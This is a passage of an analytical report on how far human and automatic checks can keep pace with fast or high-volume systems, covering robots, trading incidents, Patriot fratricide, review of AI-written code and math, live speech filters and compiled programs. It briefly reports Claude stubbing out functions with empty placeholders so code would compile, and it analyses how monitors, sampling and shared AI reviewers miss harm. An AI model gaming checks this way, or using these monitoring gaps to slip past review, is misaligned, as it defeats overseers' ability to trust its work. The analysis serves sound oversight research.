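Many machines have an emergency stop button that cuts the power as a last resort. This works for an industrial arm bolted to the floor, because its brakes lock when the current stops, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. In the pendulum model, a robot that is leaning by one degree when the power goes off leans by about 11 degrees a second later and hits the floor in under two seconds. The weight lands at about 4.4 m/s (16 km/h). A real humanoid's knees would probably give way sooner. If the robot is carrying a patient, or if someone is kneeling beside it, the emergency stop could cause an injury.

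Machine-safety engineers distinguish between cutting power at once, bringing a machine to rest and then cutting power, and bringing it to rest and leaving the power on. A balancing robot can make a controlled stop, for example by stepping into a stable stance, kneeling and then switching off, but its balance controller has to keep working throughout. If that controller is faulty, the stop may fail too, so the controller is part of the trusted computing base for stopping the robot.

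The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning robots that would fall over without continual correction. Rules for these robots have to define a safe state that the robot can reach and hold, because cutting power while it is standing would make it fall.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its large reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can detect people nearby, call a safety tool and bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model halted a humanoid when a person was near and let it resume only once the area was clear. These are the developer's own claims, and a slow model may not react in time to someone who steps in suddenly. But the design fits the timing limits, because the large model makes only the decision to stop and a fast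 controller issues the hundreds of commands needed to stand still.

### How the delays bear on the five views

No redesign would let a person approve balance commands while keeping the robot standing, so the checkpoint view fails for them. It still works one or two layers up, where an operator can approve a whole task, as with the plans described earlier, and an automatic checker can hold a chunk of actions before it runs. Google DeepMind also measures whether its reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls involving a VLA, which places a checkpoint at a layer where the commands are still few and readable.

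Judging by the numbers, automatic filters suit the fast layer, but only if they are simple. A filter that compares joint speeds with fixed limits can keep up with 200 commands a second, while the tested filters that interpret camera images cannot. The rules that depend most on meaning therefore have to apply to plans, where there is more time to check them.

The balance controller is a plausible target for verification because it is small and doesn't need retraining for every new task. Helix 02's controller has fewer parameters than some networks in the verification competition. But proving that the robot never falls would require a model of its whole body in motion, with far more state variables than the competition's control problems have. As with the robot arm, limits on force and speed can make an injury less severe, but recovery cannot undo it.

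The support for the refusal view comes from a lack of evidence. In a demonstration Figure released on 27 January 2026, Helix 02 completed 61 actions in a kitchen over four minutes without help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that there is no data on error rates. By the 3/n rule, 61 successes would at best support a claim of fewer than one failure in 20 actions, and they support less than that here because Figure chose which demonstration to release.

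Engineers could measure the lowest control layer at which approval can work. They would add delays of 10 milliseconds to two seconds to each layer of one robot in turn, and record how often it falls, hits a moving dummy or fails its task. They would also time how long people and automatic checkers need to catch, say, 99% of harmful plans. Approval can work at any layer where the check takes less time than the delay the robot can tolerate. Engineers would also have to count how many harmful movements looked harmless when checked, because someone may step into the robot's path after its plan has been approved.

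## Whether a check fits when delay defeats the action

A market order is an instruction to buy or sell at once at the best available price. A reviewer can read it as a separate unit and hold it without causing a fall, unlike a motor command for a balancing robot. But the price may have moved by the time the order goes through. Intercepting a missile, disconnecting a faulty power line and locking out a network intruder also lose their purpose if held too long.

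A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. Reading an unfamiliar alert and choosing a response takes several seconds at best, and finding out whether the alert is true often takes minutes. The table gives rough figures for how much time each action allows.

| Action | Time available | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short-circuited high-voltage line | About 0.1 seconds | Nothing |
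| Trading at a price before faster traders do | Often under a millisecond | Nothing |
| Intercepting a missile | Seconds to a few minutes | Press a button, perhaps ask a question |
| Containing a network intruder | Under a minute to several hours | Sometimes investigate |

### Power lines that disconnect automatically

A protective relay measures the voltage and current on a power line and opens a circuit breaker if they indicate a short circuit. A delay could damage equipment or make generators fall out of step with the rest of the grid. Engineers therefore make the decision in advance by choosing the relay's settings, which they can take weeks to check.

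The settings can still be wrong for a situation nobody expected. Some relays divide voltage by current and treat a low result as a sign of a distant short circuit. On 14 August 2003, a line in Ohio was carrying far more current than usual because others nearby had failed, and its voltage was low. A relay disconnected it, although there was no short circuit. The joint US-Canadian inquiry identified this as the start of an uncontrollable cascade that cut power to about 50 million people. The relay worked as set, but it could not distinguish an overload from a short circuit using those two measurements.

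People had a better chance to act earlier. The first important line had failed an hour before, which left enough time to cut demand in the area, but the local operators didn't know their alarm software had stopped working.

### A five-second pause in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% in minutes and then rebounded, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the regulators of US futures markets (the CFTC) and share trading (the SEC).

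*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the inquiry's account and analyses the trading records. A mutual fund company had started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded more, even if collapsing prices were the reason. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

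Much of the everyday buying in this market came from traders who held contracts only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so other buyers had to absorb most of the sale.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It checks whether pending stop orders, which become active when the price reaches a set level, would move the price more than six index points, and suspends all trades if they would. Traders can still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction sets the price at which trading resumes. After the pause, E-mini prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

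Nobody could have reviewed the selling program during the five-second pause, but buyers could submit new orders before any more trades went through. The pause also put no trader at a disadvantage to a faster rival, because nobody could trade. Markets are unusual among the urgent cases because an exchange can stop everyone at once, whereas a defender cannot pause an incoming missile.

The evidence that the pause caused the recovery comes from one event, with no comparable market that traded without a pause. CME Group (2010) maintains that its safeguards were effective, but it owns the exchange and is therefore an interested party. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program continued until 2:51, while the market was rising. The recovery therefore didn't depend on stopping the original seller, which makes it more plausible that the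 pause helped by bringing in buyers.

It did not protect the rest of the market. A second shortage of buyers, this time for individual securities, began at about 2:45. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Drum (2010), writing for Mother Jones, found the inquiry little reassurance, arguing that a market is not very stable if one large order can crash it.

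### Trading halts and checks before each order

Regulators extended the use of pauses. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule approved that June that required all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Regulators later revised the separate market-wide halts so that, during most of the day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes.

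Trading halts respond to prices that have already moved. In November 2010, the SEC also adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires checks before an order reaches the market. Brokers with direct access must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders whose price or size is out of range, and apparent duplicates. They must review these controls regularly, and their chief executive must certify them every year.

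A computer can make these comparisons quickly because they involve only numbers, but it can't use them to determine whether a trade is sensible or how it will interact with other trades. The mutual fund's program might well have passed, since the company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts and the program placed its orders gradually. A limit on sales over a short period could have slowed the program, but only if someone had set the limit low enough beforehand.

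### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its software. The SEC describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's router received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The old code on that server included a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the signal that had activated Power Peg,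 so when orders with that signal reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old function started without the count that would have stopped it.

The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. These produced over four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second. After 45 minutes, Knight had unwanted net positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short.

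Knight's staff had a chance to find the error before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, a Knight system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before trading began.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit could have stopped the router within about a second. Knight relied on a monitoring screen that showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

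Engineers tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg there too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. If the loss grew steadily, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

A person could have read all 212 customer orders in advance and found nothing wrong, because the harm arose later. Knight had checks earlier in the process but no adequate check on the orders leaving the router. The SEC suggested comparing those orders with the ones that had entered it. A computer could do this quickly and without judgement about markets, since a router that has received an order for 1,000 shares should not buy 100,000. Knight limited how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but not for orders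 received before the market opened, which included these 212. A price limit also wouldn't stop a system from repeatedly buying at an ordinary price.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

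The British inquiry into the first case found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The system's criteria were based on such missiles worldwide and were broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked some communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

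In the second case, the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a review that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust its software. It recommended more operator involvement. It also credited Patriot with engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Refusing every engagement would have saved the two aircraft but let all nine missiles through.

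### A missing check and one that exists in form only

Knight's router had no adequate check on its output. A person on the Patriot crew could decline to fire, but had little time and almost no evidence apart from the classification they were supposed to check.

A reviewer who is no more likely to refuse a bad action than a good one provides a check in name only. Suppose an operator rejects 5% of engagements, whether the target is a missile or a friendly aircraft. This spares 5% of the misidentified aircraft but also lets 5% of the missiles through, the same result as rejecting at random. To do better, the operator needs information that the system lacks or has misread, and enough time to use it.

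A nominal check can be worse than none, because it gives people a reason not to build a real one. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied Rule 15c3-5, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or just confirm that they existed. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, though the SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. A nominal check can also mislead investigators, because a logged approval makes the operator look responsible for a decision that the machine had in effect already made.

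### What the Pentagon requires of supervised weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that a person be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon's engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls and display easily, and must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or request the operator's input.

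The directive sets no minimum time for the operator to decide and doesn't require evidence that operators catch mistakes. It does require realistic testing and human-machine interfaces that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", so testers could measure whether operators catch mistakes.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. Their operators are likely to have the least time. The exemption makes sense if the alternative is being hit, but limiting the targets to equipment doesn't protect a crew whose aircraft the system mistakes for a missile. The US Department of Defense's 2012 policy likewise allowed supervised weapons to intercept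 such attacks but barred them from selecting people as targets.

Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the department to make its reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers, which the directive allows in cases of urgent military need. It also calls for a national law and an international treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

US policy may be moving the other way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" instead of systems where a person initiates them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the report, *El Pentágono ve un papel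 más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on weapon autonomy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

### Intrusions that spread before an analyst responds

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't govern software that responds to network intrusions. The security company CrowdStrike's 2025 threat report found that criminal intruders took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. In OpenAI's September 2026 breach, a person began reviewing the alert after 18 minutes, which would have been soon enough in the average case but far too late in the fastest.

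Companies already let software such as Microsoft's Defender disable a suspicious account or isolate a computer without waiting for an analyst, who can undo the action later. This fits the damage-limits view well, because an employee locked out by mistake can usually get back in within the hour. The same action is harder to justify if it disconnects a hospital's patient records during an emergency. An organisation can require approval for a short list of such systems and let the software isolate ordinary laptops immediately.

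These products show that organisations are willing to authorise automatic responses, but a fast response is useful only if it usually acts on the right target. To judge that, buyers would need to know how many intrusions a product contained, how many legitimate users it cut off and how long each mistake lasted.

### Choosing between filters, damage limits and refusal

Fast filters are easiest to justify where engineers can state the error as a relation between numbers, as with Knight's router. Patriot's failure was harder to filter because the classification itself was wrong, and a filter that relied on the target being classified as a missile would have allowed the system to fire.

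Damage limits would have saved Knight most of its money, and they have some value in markets because exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices. They help much less when a single action kills someone. A limit of one launch a minute would still have allowed a Patriot battery to destroy the Tornado, and might have left the battery defenceless against several missiles.

The refusal view is therefore strongest for weapons, but those who hold it also have to account for the people whom an unintercepted missile would kill. Suppose waiting ten more seconds would spare half of the misidentified aircraft but let through an extra 2% of missiles. With two such aircraft and nine missiles, as in 2003, waiting would on average save one aircraft and let through 0.18 more missiles. That looks worthwhile unless a missile would do more than about five times as much harm as the loss of an aircraft, which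 it could if it hit a crowded barracks.

The two percentages are invented, but militaries could estimate the real ones by replaying recorded radar tracks with different delays. They could also insert false tracks into exercises, as Anthropic inserted dangerous commands into its coding study, and see whether operators refuse false tracks more often than real threats. If they don't, another approval button won't help, and the remaining options are a better classifier, more time, or not using the weapon where friendly aircraft fly. For trading halts, regulators could compare shares that narrowly reached the 10% threshold with shares that narrowly missed it, which would be better evidence than a single recovery in 2010.

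## Whether review can keep up with the volume of output

A code change, unlike an incoming missile, can usually wait a day for a reviewer. If ten thousand changes arrived that day, a reviewer could still hold and refuse any one of them, but nobody would have time to read them all, so someone would have to decide which ones go unread.

### Sampling, false alarms and queues

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and its reviewers can examine 1,000. If the reviewers choose at random, they find a single bad action only 1% of the time. If 100 of the actions are bad, their chance of finding at least one is much better:

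1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover frequent misbehaviour, but a poor way to prevent a rare disaster. If an agent takes 100 bad actions, reviewers find only one on average, and the other 99 take effect. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad action they examine. If they recognised only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 63% to about 16%.

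A monitor can direct reviewers to the suspicious actions, but its false alarms take up their time. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, which uses up the whole review budget. When bad actions are rare, reviewers can keep up only if:

N × f ≤ B

Here N is the number of actions, f is the false-alarm rate and B is the review budget. If the volume grows tenfold and the budget doesn't, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.1%. Developers can usually achieve this by flagging only the most suspicious actions, but the monitor then misses more of the bad ones. The shell-command checker described earlier flagged 10% of valid commands. At 100,000 commands a day, it would produce about ten times as many false alarms as these reviewers could examine.

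If reviewers read every change, the backlog grows for as long as changes arrive faster than they can review them. If *a* changes arrive each day and reviewers can handle *c*, the backlog after *t* days is (*a* − *c*) × *t*. With 110 arrivals a day and a capacity of 100, the backlog is 300 changes after 30 working days and 2,500 after 250, when a new change waits 25 days for review.

Delays become serious even before arrivals exceed capacity, because work arrives unevenly and reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet morning to handle a busy afternoon. In the standard simple model, with random arrivals and random review times, a change takes 1/(c − a) days on average from arrival to approval, where c is the number of changes reviewers can handle per day and a is the average number that arrive. With a capacity of 100 a day, that is a tenth of a day at 90 arrivals, one day at 99 and ten days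 at 99.9.

A company can't let its review queue grow forever, so it eventually has to add reviewers, review each change less thoroughly, or, as the checkpoint view recommends, slow down the authors.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business-software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's monthly output before and after starting, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

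In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2. The main estimate of the increase associated with AI use is lower, at 1.46 times, because it excludes changes that affected the whole company. Reviewers had to handle the full increase, whatever its cause. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

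The company kept up mainly by relying on AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

Careful review did not become faster. After the target was announced, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all pull requests fell in 2026, but only because fewer of them were reviewed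 carefully.

Two common measures of quality hardly changed. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% at the start, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But the merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the reviewers deciding what to merge have changed. Reversals are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but someone must notice a fault and choose to fix it by undoing the change. He and colleagues also found no clear sign that authors had to fix more bugs soon after merging AI-authored work.

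These results are fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they provide almost no evidence about rare, serious harm. The company labelled about 59,000 of the pull requests as AI-authored. If one in 10,000 of those had contained a dangerous flaw, there would have been about six, too few to noticeably change the reversal rate even if someone had found them all.

Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that share held steady. The share for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the share was already only about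 50% before agentic tools came into use, and it then fell below 30%. A few very productive people may therefore account for much of the unreviewed code.

### A million lines of new code in 11 days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Sumner explains that he wanted Rust's compiler to rule out many of Bun's memory errors. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and 11 days later Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. One person reading at a brisk 400 lines an hour would have needed about 2,500 hours to read it. Reading it in 11 days would have taken about 29 people working eight hours a day.

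Sumner relied on three kinds of check:

- **AI review.** Two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of translated code. They saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong.
- **Tests.** Bun already had a test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On Linux it made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the code only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.
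- **Human supervision.** Sumner read much of the code beside the original, but mostly he watched the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong. When Claude got code to compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders, for example, he gave the reviewers a new rule for rejecting workarounds.

The translation still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One involved a line that looked almost identical in both languages. Zig always ran the code inside an assertion, a statement that checks for errors, but Rust removed that code from the released version. The fault was hard to spot by comparing the two texts, and it did not appear in the version developers use for debugging.

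Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the story's success. Part of the story has outside support from Willison (2026), who inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the new version of Bun. Running for weeks in a widely used product is a demanding test of ordinary reliability.

The task was also unusually easy to check, because the old program defined what the new one should do and the tests already existed. A team building a new payment system has neither.

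### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Large volumes of output should be easier to review in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and fall into 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take that person more than 30 working years.

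About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs might contain errors. Two months earlier, it had released ten results, all with complete formal proofs, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped prepare those ten manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

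The first errors emerged within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another 14. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that he is most concerned about the proofs that were not checked in Lean.

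Formally verifying a solution can take less time than finding it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and 17 hours formalising and verifying it. OpenAI could also have held back the unchecked results, since publishing a proof can wait. Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that it should have released the formally verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

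A formal proof still leaves work for human readers. Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) points out that this statement may not express what the mathematician meant, so someone has to compare the two. The paper also cites research on another set of AI-written results in which the statements people had to check were only a small fraction of the formal text, so they still had to review some of it, but much less.

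The formal proof doesn't necessarily show that the written paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that OpenAI's formal proof does not match its paper, and that some of the paper's claims go beyond what Lean checked. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the Lean code probably contains a correct solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the problem may be solved, but no computer has checked the argument mathematicians are reading in the paper.

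Lean also cannot check whether a result is new or worth knowing. Scientific American reported that one of OpenAI's earlier results was less original than it first appeared, because its main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

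OpenAI was more cautious with a later result, a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It announced the proof but gave the 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Mathematicians have criticised the secrecy, which prevents anyone else from helping to check the proof. With unlimited time, five reviewers may be able to check one such proof, but they could not check hundreds.

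### Live speech and video

A manuscript can wait months for review, but someone talking to an AI system expects an answer almost immediately. In conversation, people often reply within a quarter of a second. A developer can screen live speech by buffering a short stretch of audio, converting it to text, and having a classifier check it before the listener hears it. Broadcasters similarly delay live programmes by several seconds to remove swearing.

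Suppose the classifier needs two seconds of speech to judge what the system is saying and another half second to decide. A 2.5-second buffer keeps the listener from hearing any of a sentence that the classifier flags as harmful in that time, but it delays every answer by 2.5 seconds. Without a buffer, the listener hears 2.5 seconds of speech before the sound stops, or about six words at 150 words a minute. Six words are seldom enough to explain how to build a weapon, but they can reveal a patient's diagnosis or a short password, and the listener still has that information after the sound stops.

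Developers can reduce the wait if the system generates speech faster than it plays it. At twice playback speed, the system is 2.5 seconds ahead after playing 2.5 seconds, so the classifier can check later sentences without adding a pause. The opening words still have to wait or go unchecked. If the user interrupts, the system must discard the speech it has prepared, and the opening words of the new answer have to wait or go unchecked too.

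Video puts more information into the same interval. At 30 frames a second, a viewer sees 75 frames in 2.5 seconds, and one frame can show a full page of text. A classifier that checks one frame a second could miss a page that appears for half a second, while someone recording the screen could pause the recording and read it. Checking every frame would include that page but require 30 times as many checks.

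OpenAI has described both approaches in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The 2024 card for GPT-4o describes a classifier that runs while the model is speaking and blocks the output if the voice no longer matches the approved one. In internal tests, it caught all meaningful deviations. OpenAI also runs a moderation model on transcripts of the speech. The card does not report how much a listener hears before the output is blocked, which is needed to judge how well the check works as prevention. The card for Sora 2, a video generator released in 2025, describes checks on the finished video before the user receives it. This ordinary pre-execution check works because the user is waiting for a clip rather than holding a conversation.

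Short buffers are also poor at catching harm that develops slowly. A system might spend 20 minutes persuading a lonely person to stop taking their medication without saying a single alarming sentence. A second monitor could read the whole conversation every minute, but the person would already have heard those words, so it could prevent only what came next.

### When AI systems review other AI systems

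One answer to these difficulties is to add AI reviewers as fast as AI authors, and cost is not a strong objection. Sumner estimates that writing, reviewing and correcting the Bun translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or roughly 16 cents for each line added. A person paid $100 an hour to read 400 lines an hour would cost 25 cents a line for reading alone. AI checks can still become expensive as teams use more of them. At the company in the productivity study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times.

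AI reviewers can also be better than people at some checks, as Anthropic's classifier was at spotting dangerous commands. In the Bun project, code that had compiled without errors contained a bug that would have made the program free the same memory twice, and AI reviewers caught it.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Extra reviewers help most when they miss faults independently, which copies of one model do not. Suppose each copy misses 10% of faults, half of which no copy can recognise and half of which each copy misses independently. Two copies together then miss about 5.3% of faults, and a hundred copies still miss 5%. Giving a reviewer a fresh context, as Sumner did, keeps the author's reasoning from influencing it, but the two still share the same training. Compilers, tests and formal proofs are valuable partly because they fail for different reasons than models do. A model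 from another company may help too, though it probably learned from much of the same text.

Some harm is visible only when pieces of work are considered together. One change might collect customers' addresses for a delivery feature, and another might send all stored customer data to an outside analytics service. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they leak the addresses. A similar problem occurred by accident in the mathematical manuscripts, where two of the withdrawn ones failed because of an error in a third.

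Adding reviewers doesn't automatically solve this, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of changes. A thousand changes form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million. Reviewers can avoid comparing every pair if they know what to track, as with the monitor for the password file. If someone has identified the harm in advance, a company could track which parts of its software receive customer data, or test the finished system as a whole.

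### Measuring whether review is keeping pace

The share of work that someone has approved is a poor measure of whether review is keeping up, because people can keep it high by reading less carefully. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. They also want companies to decide beforehand which changes can go ahead without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

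Planted faults would be a more direct test. Each month, a company could add known faults to a realistic copy of its work and record how many its reviewers found, how serious the missed ones were, and how long the reviews took. If output tripled and reviewers still found the same share of faults within the same time, review would be keeping pace for faults of that kind. If the share fell as output rose, stable merge and reversal rates would be weak evidence that review was keeping up. Some faults should span several changes, and people who didn't build the AI reviewer should design them, or the test may leave out the kinds of faults the AI reviewer misses.

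Companies could also have experts examine a random sample of the changes that only AI has reviewed. By the 3/n rule, 300 thorough examinations without a serious fault would suggest that fewer than 1% of such changes contained one. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 would take 30,000 examinations without a serious fault. At two hours each, that is more than 30 years of work for one person. Sampling can therefore show that AI review is generally sound, but hardly that it is safe where one missed fault could be catastrophic.

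## Whether a check can judge compiled programs, model weights and learned controllers

An expert who reviews a code change for two hours can at least follow it line by line, but could study the complete file of a compiled program or trained neural network for months and still not know what it will do.

A monitor handles the delivery of such a file like any ordinary action. If an agent asks to install a new controller on a robot, the scaffold holds the request and a reviewer can refuse it. But approving the installation also approves every command the controller will later issue, about 1.6 billion a year at 50 a second. The check is useful only if the reviewer can tell from the file what those commands will be like.

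### What a reviewer can read in a compiled program

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. It typically discards the names programmers gave functions and variables, and it rearranges the code to run faster, for example by writing out a loop as a long series of repeated instructions. Decompilers turn the result back into something like source code, but with made-up names such as `FUN_00130550`. A reviewer can also list the text stored in the file and the operating-system functions it calls, which may reveal that a calculator program can open network connections.

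A reviewer can read every instruction in a compiled program, but working out what the instructions do together can be very hard. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the backups, it could also be used to tell whether any program P finishes. One could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then deletes the backups. The new program would delete them only if P finished, so checking it would reveal whether P finishes. Turing showed that this is impossible for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

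Rice's theorem applies to source code as much as to compiled files, yet people still review source code usefully. A company can rely on a checker that cannot judge every program, as long as it is right whenever it approves one. The company can refuse any program the checker is unsure about. It can also accept only programs written in a restricted language, such as one where every loop has a fixed limit, or require a proof with each program, as in proof-carrying code. Each of these approaches will reject some harmless programs.

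### Clean source code and an altered program

A company could also demand the source code, review it, and compile it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that this is not enough, because a compiler is itself a compiled program. An altered compiler can add unwanted behaviour to a program whose source code is clean, and can add the same alteration to the next version of the compiler when it is used to compile it. The company could then read the source code of both the program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

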